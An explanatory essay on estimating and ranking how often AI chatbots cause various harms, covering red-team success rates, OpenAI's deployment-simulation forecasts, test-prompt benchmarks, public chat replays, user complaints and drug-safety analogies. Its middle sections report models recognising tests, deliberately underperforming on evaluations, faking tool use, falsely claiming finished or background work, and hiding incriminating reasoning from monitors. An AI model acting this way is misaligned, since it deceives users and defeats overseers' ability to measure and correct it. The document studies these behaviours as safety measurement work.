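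This disagreement matters even more for ranking harms than for ranking models, because the errors were concentrated in particular categories. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that human labelers counted as successes, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI's tool has no misinformation category, so it missed many of these too. It also flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the labelers didn't count as successes. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. A team that used OpenAI's tool to rank harms would probably place weapons too high and misinformation too low.

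Even a single grader can give very different success rates depending on the cutoff. One of the eight graders scored responses from 1 to 5. Wan and colleagues found a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more as successes, but 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

The human labels are one person's judgement, so they don't settle which grader was right. But to estimate incidence rates, the red team's definition of success has to match the definition of harm in the logs. If the red team counts every reply that isn't a refusal, and the log grader counts only replies that could plausibly cause harm, multiplying attempts by the red team's success rate will overestimate the harm. The overestimate will be largest in categories where models often give vague or useless answers.

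### Categories with one test request

Many red-team rankings also depend on very few test cases. Neuwinger and colleagues sorted their 200 requests into 21 detailed categories, ten of which contained one to five requests. Intellectual property, which contained only one request, ranked third by average success rate. Its success rate ranged from zero on GPT-OSS-20B to 27.8% on Gemma 4 31B.

The hundreds of variants of that request show how models respond to one request in many wordings and languages, but a different request about intellectual property might give a completely different result. An error bar based on the number of responses would therefore be far too narrow.

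In *SIR* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents that operate computers, service disruption had the highest success rate on all three models, at 100%, 75% and 75%, but the category had only four cases. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

The ranking of larger categories can also change with the test set. On the HarmBench requests, a broad category called "harm and misuse" (103 requests) had a higher success rate than crimes (76 requests) on every model that Neuwinger and colleagues tested. On a second set of prompts, crimes had the higher success rate.

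### Near misses in older industries

Long before AI, engineers used near misses to estimate the risk of accidents that almost never happen, and an attempt that a model refuses is a kind of near miss.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Nuclear plants report faults and unplanned shutdowns, and analysts screen out the minor ones. For the rest, they use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the event would have led to reactor core damage. An event generally counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million. According to the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Analysts examined 24 as potential precursors and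 confirmed nine, and an inspection added a tenth.

Counting these events would be a poor guide to risk, because some near misses come much closer to an accident than others. In 1978, faulty instruments at the Rancho Seco plant in California led operators to believe that a steam generator contained enough water while it was drying out. The NRC puts the chance of core damage in that event at 30%, which is 300,000 times the usual threshold for a precursor. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the group's total risk.

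The NRC multiplies each near miss by its chance of becoming an accident, which is the same calculation as multiplying attempts by their success rate. It estimates that chance using detailed engineering models of each plant, while AI developers have to rely on red-team results, which are much rougher.

In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. If this "accident triangle" held for every type of accident, we could rank serious accidents by counting only the harmless ones.

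Heinrich's ratio of minor to severe accidents doesn't seem to be stable. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety consultant Fred Manuele objects that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explanation. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* found that the ratios of minor to severe outcomes varied markedly in emergency department visits and medication errors. Teaching material from the Open University describes British government studies in which the ratios differed markedly between types of organisation. Fatal accidents can also have different causes from non-fatal ones. In *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents identical versus differential causation*, a study of 99 serious workplace accidents, the 20 fatal ones differed from the others in both type and contributing factors.

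Near misses are more useful for comparing places than for comparing types of accident. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) followed more than 25,000 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines with more nonfatal incidents in one year were more likely to have a death in the next. More severe incidents generally predicted deaths better, as the triangle implies, although this pattern depended on how they divided injuries by severity.

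By analogy, an increase in refused requests for weapons instructions could be a useful warning about that harm. It wouldn't show whether the harm is more common than fraud, because the model may refuse one kind of request much more reliably than the other. Still, if a team could use only one number, attempts might be a better choice than attack success rates. In the earlier example, where attempts varied more than success rates, the correlation with the incidence rate is about 0.89 for attempts and 0.45 for success rates.

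### New categories and severity

Red teams are much better at showing that a harm can happen than how often it does. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red-teaming from their criticism, since an "existence proof" doesn't depend on a percentage. When a harm has never appeared in the logs, the model may be incapable of it, or nobody may have tried. A single confirmed success by a red-teamer rules out the first explanation. The safety team can then add the category to its list, write a grader for it and start counting attempts, even though it can't yet rank the harm.

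Red-teamers also produce examples from which experts can judge severity when the logs contain none. A reply that complies with a request for a weapon may contain working instructions or nonsense. An expert who knows the subject can tell which, and the answer could change the severity weight by a factor of a hundred. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can program can check whether code would work, but may not notice a false claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Red-teamers also tend to push for the worst reply they can get, so their examples probably overstate the severity of what an ordinary user would receive.

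## Do test prompts and replayed conversations give the right order?

Red-team results don't show how often users attempt each harm. Developers can avoid that gap by starting from real conversations. They can collect prompts that made earlier models fail and test a new model on them, or replay an ordinary sample of past conversations with the new model answering. OpenAI did both for the same models, then measured how often each harm occurred after release. The replayed conversations put the nine harms with known rates in nearly the right order, while scores on the test prompts ordered them much less accurately. But OpenAI could have done about as well as the replays by assuming that each new model would misbehave as often as the last one.

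### How deployment simulation works

For their deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and removed everything that came after each message in its conversation. The new model then wrote the next reply. An automated audit searched these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet, and the team set a fixed grading prompt for each category. The forecast for each category was the share of replies that the grader flagged. After release, the team ran the same graders on the new model's real traffic to check the forecasts.

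The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven of its 20 categories concern harmful content, such as hate or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to be working in the background.

A random sample of old conversations contains each kind of request about as often as real traffic does. The number of harmful responses in a replay of the sample therefore reflects how often users attempt each harm, how often they succeed, and how often it happens when nobody sought it. A team using red-team results has to estimate each of these separately.

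Rare harms are just as rare in replayed turns as in logged ones, so replaying conversations still produces counts of zero. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The main benefit of replaying is that a team gets its count before release, when it can still change the model.

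The method also covers only one reply per conversation. If a new model gradually draws a user into an unhealthy attachment over 30 turns, a replay that starts from another model's conversation may miss it. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but the estimates did not meaningfully improve.

### The rival forecasts

OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts for nine of the content categories. It consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and OpenAI publishes the scores in the safety documents for its models.

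A score on these prompts isn't an incidence rate, so Williams and colleagues converted it into one. For each category they fitted the line

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the share of test replies that were unsafe and $q$ is the real rate. They used the scores and real rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to find $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then put in GPT-5.4's score to forecast its rate.

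Each line has two unknowns and only three data points, so it can easily be wrong. Repeating the calculation with the published figures gives a slope of about −0.6 for violent wrongdoing and −1.0 for sexual content. In those categories, the line predicts a lower real rate for a model that fails more test prompts. GPT-5 failed on 1.8% of the violent wrongdoing prompts but had the highest real rate of the three models, at 35.2 per 100,000 turns. GPT-5.1 failed on 4.1% and had a real rate of 19.7.

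The other competing method was the *previous-rate baseline*, which uses the previous model's real rate as the forecast for the next model. It needs no test or simulation and covers all 20 categories.

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They later made the replays more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts without knowing the results, but not entirely before the release. The comparisons for earlier models were retrospective.

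### How accurate were the forecasts?

One test was whether a signal could predict if a harm would become more or less common with the next model. Three model changes and nine content categories gave 27 comparisons, and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

Three of the test prompts' six mistakes were about extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the scores predicted no change while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the test prompts in 7, a much smaller gap. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where little changed, simulation was right 20 times and the test prompts 16 times.

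Williams and colleagues compared the forecast rates for GPT-5.4 with the real ones. Simulation beat Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047 on a score based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the team found and fixed an error in its Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The fix made those estimates more accurate. Before it, simulation had won in eight categories with a p-value of 0.006. Williams and colleagues say the final result shouldn't count as confirmatory.

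Simulation didn't beat the previous model's rates overall. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Two categories show why the result was so mixed:

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate per 100,000 | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

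Simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would become three times as common. It also forecast that fabricated facts would halve, but they became somewhat more common.

Williams and colleagues stress that simulation beat the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours simulation, because the previous rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Simulation beat the previous rate in only three of the nine categories that changed less. A safety team can't know in advance which categories will change, so the result for all 20 is a better guide to what it would gain from simulation. Still, a team can sometimes use simulation to foresee that a harm will become more common, which it can never do with the previous rate alone.

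OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, which would mean predicting either 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 when the real number is 10. The worst errors were far larger. Simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking" by GPT-5.4, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

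To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between these replies and the real ones had to come from the replay software. The software caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that the replies were generated on a different system from the one that serves real users, and says it has since fixed this.

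A flaw in the replay environment can distort the ranking because it doesn't affect all harms equally. A replay can reproduce a hateful reply with text alone, but it can reproduce calculator hacking only if the browser works as it does in ChatGPT.

Coding agents are even harder to replay, because they may run hundreds of commands on files that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the team wants to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the computer's responses, and tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's staff. A third model tried to tell the real version of each task from the simulated one. With a basic simulator, it mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the same as guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original session, the code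 as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

### Ranking the nine harms

A team that wants to rank harms can tolerate many of these errors. For example, if every forecast were half the real rate, the order would still be correct. The table shows each method's results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 turns except in the last column.

| Harm category | Real rate | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Challenging Prompts, fitted | Challenging Prompts, share failed |
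|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 | 6.7% |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 21.0% |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 5.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 2.9% |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 16.9% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 3.4% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 | 0.0% |
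| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 1.3% |

Williams and colleagues don't report how well each signal ranks the harms, but their published rates are enough to calculate it. All the rank correlations in this subsection are new calculations from those rates. For GPT-5 and its scores on the Challenging Prompts, the calculation goes as follows:

| Harm category | Real rate per 100,000 | Rank | Share of test prompts failed | Rank | $d^2$ |
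|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 1 | 5.4% | 5 | 16 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 2 | 1.8% | 7 | 25 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 3 | 24.1% | 1 | 4 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 4 | 11.4% | 3 | 1 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 5 | 11.7% | 2 | 9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 6 | 9.1% | 4 | 4 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 7 | 5.1% | 6 | 1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 8 | 0.9% | 8 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 9 | 0.0% | 9 | 0 |

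The squared differences add up to 60, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 60)/(9 × 80) = 0.50. Over two-thirds of the total comes from sexual content and violent wrongdoing, which the test prompts placed far too low.

The same calculation for all four models gives these correlations with the real order. Harms with the same score each get the average of their ranks.

| Model | Challenging Prompts, share failed | Previous model's rate | Simulation |
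|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

With only nine categories, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and Challenging Prompts reached that only for GPT-5.4. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.50 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.9. The rows also aren't independent tests, because they use the same nine harms, whose rates tend to be similar across models.

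Raw test scores seem to rank harms less well than the other two methods, since they came last for all three models where a comparison is possible. The figures can't show whether simulation ranks harms better than the previous model's rates do. For GPT-5.4, the two methods' correlations differ by only 0.017. Swapping two neighbours in a list of nine would lower a perfect correlation by the same amount. For GPT-5.2, the previous model's rates did better. Simulation forecast 6.2 cases of violent wrongdoing per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 24.9.

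The individual mistakes are more informative than the correlations. For GPT-5.4, simulation ranked the top four harms correctly. It misplaced non-violent wrongdoing, violence and sexual content involving minors, whose real rates lie between 11.4 and 13.7, and it swapped extremism and self-harm. The real rates of these misranked harms are so close to their neighbours' that the real order could itself be due to chance.

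The previous model's rates put violent wrongdoing above hate, which is a more serious mistake because hate was actually about two and a half times as common. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hate more than doubled and violent wrongdoing fell by over a third, and simulation detected both changes.

Across all 20 categories, the correlation for GPT-5.4 is 0.83 for simulation and 0.88 for the previous rates. Most of this gap comes from calculator hacking, which was the eighth most common category in real use but the nineteenth in the simulation. Without it, both correlations are 0.92.

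The correlations are high partly because Williams and colleagues used the same graders on the replayed conversations and the real ones. That is sensible for checking a forecast, but if the self-harm grader wrongly flags many harmless conversations, it will do so in both samples, and the two orders will agree even if both rank self-harm too high. A correlation of 0.93 therefore shows that replays predict the graders' later results, but not that those results are correct.

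### Harms without a track record

The fitted Challenging Prompts estimates rank GPT-5.4's harms with a correlation of 0.93, against 0.78 for the raw scores. Most of the improvement probably comes from the real rates of earlier models. Each category's fitted line passes close to those rates, so the estimates would get most of the order right even without the new test scores. They also repeat the old rates' mistake of putting violent wrongdoing above hate.

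Fitting one line to all the categories together wouldn't fix the ranking, because the line would either keep the order of the test scores or reverse it entirely. To move sexual content above violence, the team has to know something about those two harms beyond their test scores.

This is a serious limitation for rare harms. A team may need a ranking precisely because it has never seen a case. It then has no earlier rates to fit a line to, and the previous rate is zero for every harm. It can use only the raw test scores and a very large replay.

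The raw scores tend to be wrong in the same ways. Sexual content was always the most or second most common of the nine harms in real use, but it ranked fifth, seventh, fifth and third on the test prompts. Depictions of violence ranked second or fourth on the test prompts, but never higher than fifth in real use.

How often people make each kind of request could explain much of this. GPT-5.4 failed on violence prompts two and a half times as often as on sexual prompts, yet in real use forbidden sexual content was eight times as common as forbidden violent content. If the prompts in both categories were typical of what users ask, users would have to make about 20 times as many sexual requests as violent ones, which is plausible for a chatbot. But the prompts aren't typical, because OpenAI picked ones that models had failed on, and they may be harder in some categories than in others.

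*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes the same correction that works for red-team results, which is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model doesn't refuse by how common that kind of request is in real use. Models refuse at similar rates in every category, which the paper attributes to the design of the benchmarks, but the corrected figures differ widely between categories. The correction also seems right for Challenging Prompts, but Williams and colleagues don't publish the number of requests in each category, so outsiders can't check whether it would fix the order of the nine harms.

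Test prompts also become less useful over time, because developers work on the failures they know about. A new model may pass every prompt in a category and still fail on requests that nobody put in the test. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the share of non-violent wrongdoing prompts that the model failed fell from 7.7% to zero, but the real rate only fell from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. The fitted forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the real rate. Once several categories reach zero on a test, they are tied, which is the same problem the team was trying to avoid in the logs.

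### When a model recognises a test

Many tests use invented scenarios instead of real prompts, and models can often tell. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its harm score will be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations.

Test recognition can change the ranking when some tests are easier to recognise than others. If it lowered every failure rate by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. Suppose a model fails on 10% of fraud prompts and 6% of self-harm prompts when it thinks they are real, and never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the fraud prompts and 20% of the self-harm prompts, the measured failure rates will be 2% and 4.8%, and self-harm will wrongly rank first.

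Williams and colleagues used three methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognizes tests. In the first, they gave a separate copy of the model a full conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test. In the other two, they used monitors to search the model's private reasoning. The second method looked for statements that the model was being tested for alignment, and the third looked more broadly for thoughts about how someone might grade or oversee it, which they call metagaming.

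| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 100% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every traditional test, including ordinary coding and mathematics exams. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or instructions to write a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

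Without being asked, the model thought about being tested far more often in some scenarios than in others. It mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning 43.7% of the time in one set of scenarios, about sabotaging safety evaluations, and never in several others, including one about sabotaging mathematical work. The monitors also judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. A ranking of misaligned behaviours based on these scenarios could easily reflect how artificial each scenario looked.

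Replays largely avoid this problem because they use real conversations. The model mentioned an alignment test even less often in replays than in real use. One commenter in an online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues suggested that this happened because tool errors and other surprises make models suspicious, and basic replays contain fewer of them. If so, a more realistic replay might make the model slightly more suspicious, as real use does.

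Test recognition probably doesn't explain why Challenging Prompts ranked the nine harms badly. Those prompts come from real users too, and OpenAI says tests drawn from real traffic don't have this problem.

In both replays and real logs, graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's reasoning, because a reply alone may not show, for example, whether the model knew that a fact was made up. OpenAI reports in its safety document for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that the model is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If that continues, fabricated facts could drop in the ranking without becoming rarer, while hate and harassment, which graders can judge from the reply, would stay where they were.

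### Replaying public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't replay its private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace them. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing their chats. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

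Rates estimated from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. If errors of that size went in opposite directions for two harms, the WildChat estimates could put them in the wrong order even when one was almost six times as common as the other. With private data, this could happen only up to a ratio of about three. Those are unlucky cases, but of the nine harms, only sexual content is more than six times as common as violence.

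Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar test with five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Rates on WildChat correlated with real rates at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. That is enough to separate very common failures from very rare ones, but not to order harms with similar rates.

WildChat did worst on six categories that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is to be expected, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

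Those six categories include GPT-5.4's four most common failures in real use: fabricated facts, false claims to have finished a task, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools. WildChat is therefore least reliable for these common failures, which a safety team would probably look at first. Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, and without it Sheahan and Carroll's predictions for concealed uncertainty were about three times worse.

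The correlation of 0.65 is the most relevant result here for ranking harms because it includes differences between categories, although it compares rates rather than ranks. The rank correlations of 0.57 and 0.973 are for ranking models. The 0.57 compares models on one category at a time, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether harassment is more common than fraud.

The 0.973 agreement with Petri is even less relevant to ranking harms, because the grader marked each WildChat reply for *any* behaviour it considered misaligned, with no list of categories. Petri targets serious misconduct, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may measure general quality, such as whether a model follows instructions and admits uncertainty. If so, the agreement is no evidence that WildChat can be used to estimate how common any particular serious failure is.

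### Failures that nobody has listed

Test prompts can only measure harms that someone has already thought of. A replay can also reveal new ones, because an auditor can search the replies for anything unusual.

There has been only one chance so far to test whether this works. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later ran their audit on a simulation of that model's release, where it would have found the behaviour in time. This was an easy case, since OpenAI notes that calculator hacking by GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence that the audit is sensitive enough. For GPT-5.4, they predicted no new type of misalignment at or above their detection limit of about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations, and their audit of real traffic found none.

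That limit applies to the 700,000 real conversations they checked after release. By the same calculation, a smaller replay of 200,000 conversations could only rule out new failures that occur at least 10 times per 100,000, which is more often than either extremism or self-harm.

An unrealistic replay can hide even a common failure. In the simulation of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking occurred 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, below the detection limit for the full 700,000 conversations. After release, it occurred about 36 times per 100,000 real turns. If the behaviour had been new in that model, the audit might well have missed it before release.

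## What can user reports and incident databases reveal?

A company can grade only a small sample of its logs, but anyone who uses the product can report a problem. If a product handles a billion turns a month, a harm that occurs once in 10 million turns will occur about 100 times, and some of those 100 users may complain. Reports can therefore reveal harms too rare to show up in a log sample or a replay. They are much less useful for ranking, because people report some harms far more readily than others.

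### Cases, noticing and reporting

The expected number of reports about a harm is

$$R = C \times p_n \times p_r$$

where $C$ is the number of cases, $p_n$ is the chance that somebody notices a case, and $p_r$ is the chance that a person who notices it reports it. In this invented example, the reports give the wrong order:

| Harm category | Cases per month | Chance of noticing | Chance of reporting | Reports |
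|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated sources | 10,000 | 5% | 2% | 10 |
| Help with scams | 2,000 | 100% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Unauthorised deletions | 500 | 90% | 20% | 90 |

Fabricated sources are 20 times as common as deletions but produce a ninth as many reports, because a deletion is 180 times as likely to lead to a report (18% against 0.1%).

Users have little reason to report harmful content they wanted, such as a convincing scam message. They can't report a failure they don't detect, such as an invented citation that looks real. Other harms fall on people who never see the conversation, including the person who receives the scam message. Most of the nine ChatGPT harms with known rates are kinds of content users often ask for, so complaints would probably be a poor guide to how these harms rank.

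### Worsening mood as a signal

A developer can also look for signs of trouble in conversations that nobody reported. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. The judges then considered whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

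If mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they can help reviewers find violations. But about 90% of the conversations with violations will still be elsewhere.

The signal is also stronger for some harms than for others. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, and the user grew frustrated after waiting for hours. In another, it wrote a message asking a third person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges caught this only because the user's messages to that person were full of distress, which a calm scammer would not have shown. Sheahan calls it "a fortunate catch". If the two harms were equally frequent, but mood worsened in 60% of conversations with false promises and 5% of those with scam help, false promises would look 12 times as common.

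Sheahan doesn't publish how strong the signal is for each type of violation, so outsiders can't correct for this. The judges did reproduce known differences between models, such as GPT-5 making fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o, but comparing models is easier than ranking harms.

### Under-reporting in drug safety

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades, and researchers have often checked those reports against more complete records. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions that intensive monitoring detected had never reached the reporting system.

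If every reaction had the same 94% chance of going unreported, underreporting would not change the ranking. But in the middle half of the studies, the share that went unreported ranged from 82% to 98%, so between 2% and 18% of reactions were reported, a ninefold difference. If reporting rates varied that much between the nine ChatGPT harms, the variation could reverse the order of 30 of the 36 possible pairs.

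The differences between individual reactions can be even larger. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, cite an earlier finding that this US system received reports of 68% of polio cases caused by the oral vaccine, but under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Their own study compared reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, with rates from health records:

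| Vaccine | Cases per million doses | Reports per million doses | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 H1N1 flu | 6.08 | 1.33 | 22% |
| 2012–13 seasonal flu | 4.94 | 0.59 | 12% |
| HPV | 0.36 | 0.23 | 64% |

The reports keep the right order here, but they greatly understate the gaps. The disorder was about 14 times as common after the seasonal flu vaccine as after the HPV vaccine, and only 2.6 times as often reported. (The HPV rate comes from a single case, so its 64% is very uncertain.)

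A team can't assume that its users will report the worst harms, because people don't always report severe harms more reliably than others. In Hazell and Shakir's review, doctors in some general practice studies left a median of 80% of serious drug reactions unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospital studies, the figure for serious reactions was still 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes were reported to the national programme.

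Uneven reporting can badly distort a ranking. *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British voluntary reports with hospital records for 20 types of drug reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases, depending on the type.

*Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* (Graeff, Wehler and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,022 voluntary reports in Germany with 2,215 cases that trained staff had recorded in emergency departments there. Drugs that lower blood fats, such as statins, were the most common suspects in the voluntary reports. In the emergency departments, they weren't among the top five groups, and drugs that prevent blood clots came first. Some of this difference is real, because emergency departments see more severe reactions. But Graeff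 and colleagues also note that people often reported drugs that were new or in the news.

An AI developer could measure under-reporting the way Miller and colleagues did, by dividing the rate of complaints about a harm by its rate in graded logs. That would work for harassment, which is common enough to count. For a harm with no cases in the logs, the developer would have to guess what share of cases users report, and judging by the drug studies, that guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

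### Publicity changes the order

Even a correction that works one year may fail the next, because news coverage changes what people report. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that the national monitoring centre received about 6 reports a month about the drug before any media coverage. During a series of television news stories in late 2018, it received about 79 a month. The table shows the average number of monthly reports for six symptoms:

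| Symptom | Named on television | Before any coverage | After television coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | Yes | 0.4 | 24.0 |
| Foggy brain | Yes | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| "Brain zaps" | Yes | 0 | 7.0 |
| Dizziness | No | 0.2 | 7.0 |
| Irritability | No | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Drug withdrawal | No | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Before the coverage, suicidal thoughts and drug withdrawal were tied for the most reports. Afterwards, people reported suicidal thoughts more than five times as often as withdrawal. Some patients may really have felt worse because the news led them to expect side effects, which is the effect MacKrill and colleagues set out to study. An AI system's replies don't depend as directly on what its users have seen on television, but users who have heard about a failure are more likely to notice and report it.

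### Disproportionality analysis

Drug regulators can't calculate rates from reports alone, so they check whether a drug has an unusually large share of reports about a particular reaction. This method, called disproportionality analysis, needs only the reports themselves.

Suppose an AI company has received 21,000 complaints, 1,000 of them about its coding agent. An analyst who is interested in unauthorised deletions sorts the complaints into a two-by-two table:

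| | Unauthorised deletion | Any other problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | $a$ = 12 | $b$ = 988 | 1,000 |
| All other products | $c$ = 40 | $d$ = 19,960 | 20,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* compares the share of deletion complaints in the two rows:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{12/1{,}000}{40/20{,}000} = \frac{1.2\%}{0.2\%} = 6$$

The share of complaints about deletions is six times as high for the coding agent as for other products, so the analyst should look into those deletions.

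The ratio is useful because it cancels out some reporting biases. If users of the coding agent are twice as likely to complain about everything, both $a$ and $b$ double and the ratio stays at 6. If people are ten times as likely to report deletions as other problems, whichever product they use, $a$ and $c$ both rise tenfold and the ratio hardly changes.

But the frequency of the harm cancels out too. Suppose 300 complaints about the coding agent and 6,000 about other products involve false claims that a task was finished. Both shares are 30%, so the ratio is 1. Ranking by this ratio would put deletions above false claims, even though the coding agent has 25 times as many complaints about false claims. The ratio measures how unusual the number of reports about a product is, given the reports about other products. It doesn't use exposure, so it would be the same whether the coding agent had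 handled a thousand turns or a billion.

The ratio can also change when the number of deletions stays the same. If a publicised bug brings in another 1,000 complaints about the coding agent, the share of its complaints that involve deletions falls from 1.2% to 0.6%, and the ratio halves.

Small counts cause another problem. If one user complains that the coding agent emailed a stranger, and nobody has made that complaint about any other product, the ratio is infinite because $c$ is zero. The statistician William DuMouchel dealt with this in *Bayesian Data Mining in Large Frequency Tables* (1999) by shrinking ratios towards values typical of the whole database, most strongly for ratios based on only one or two reports.

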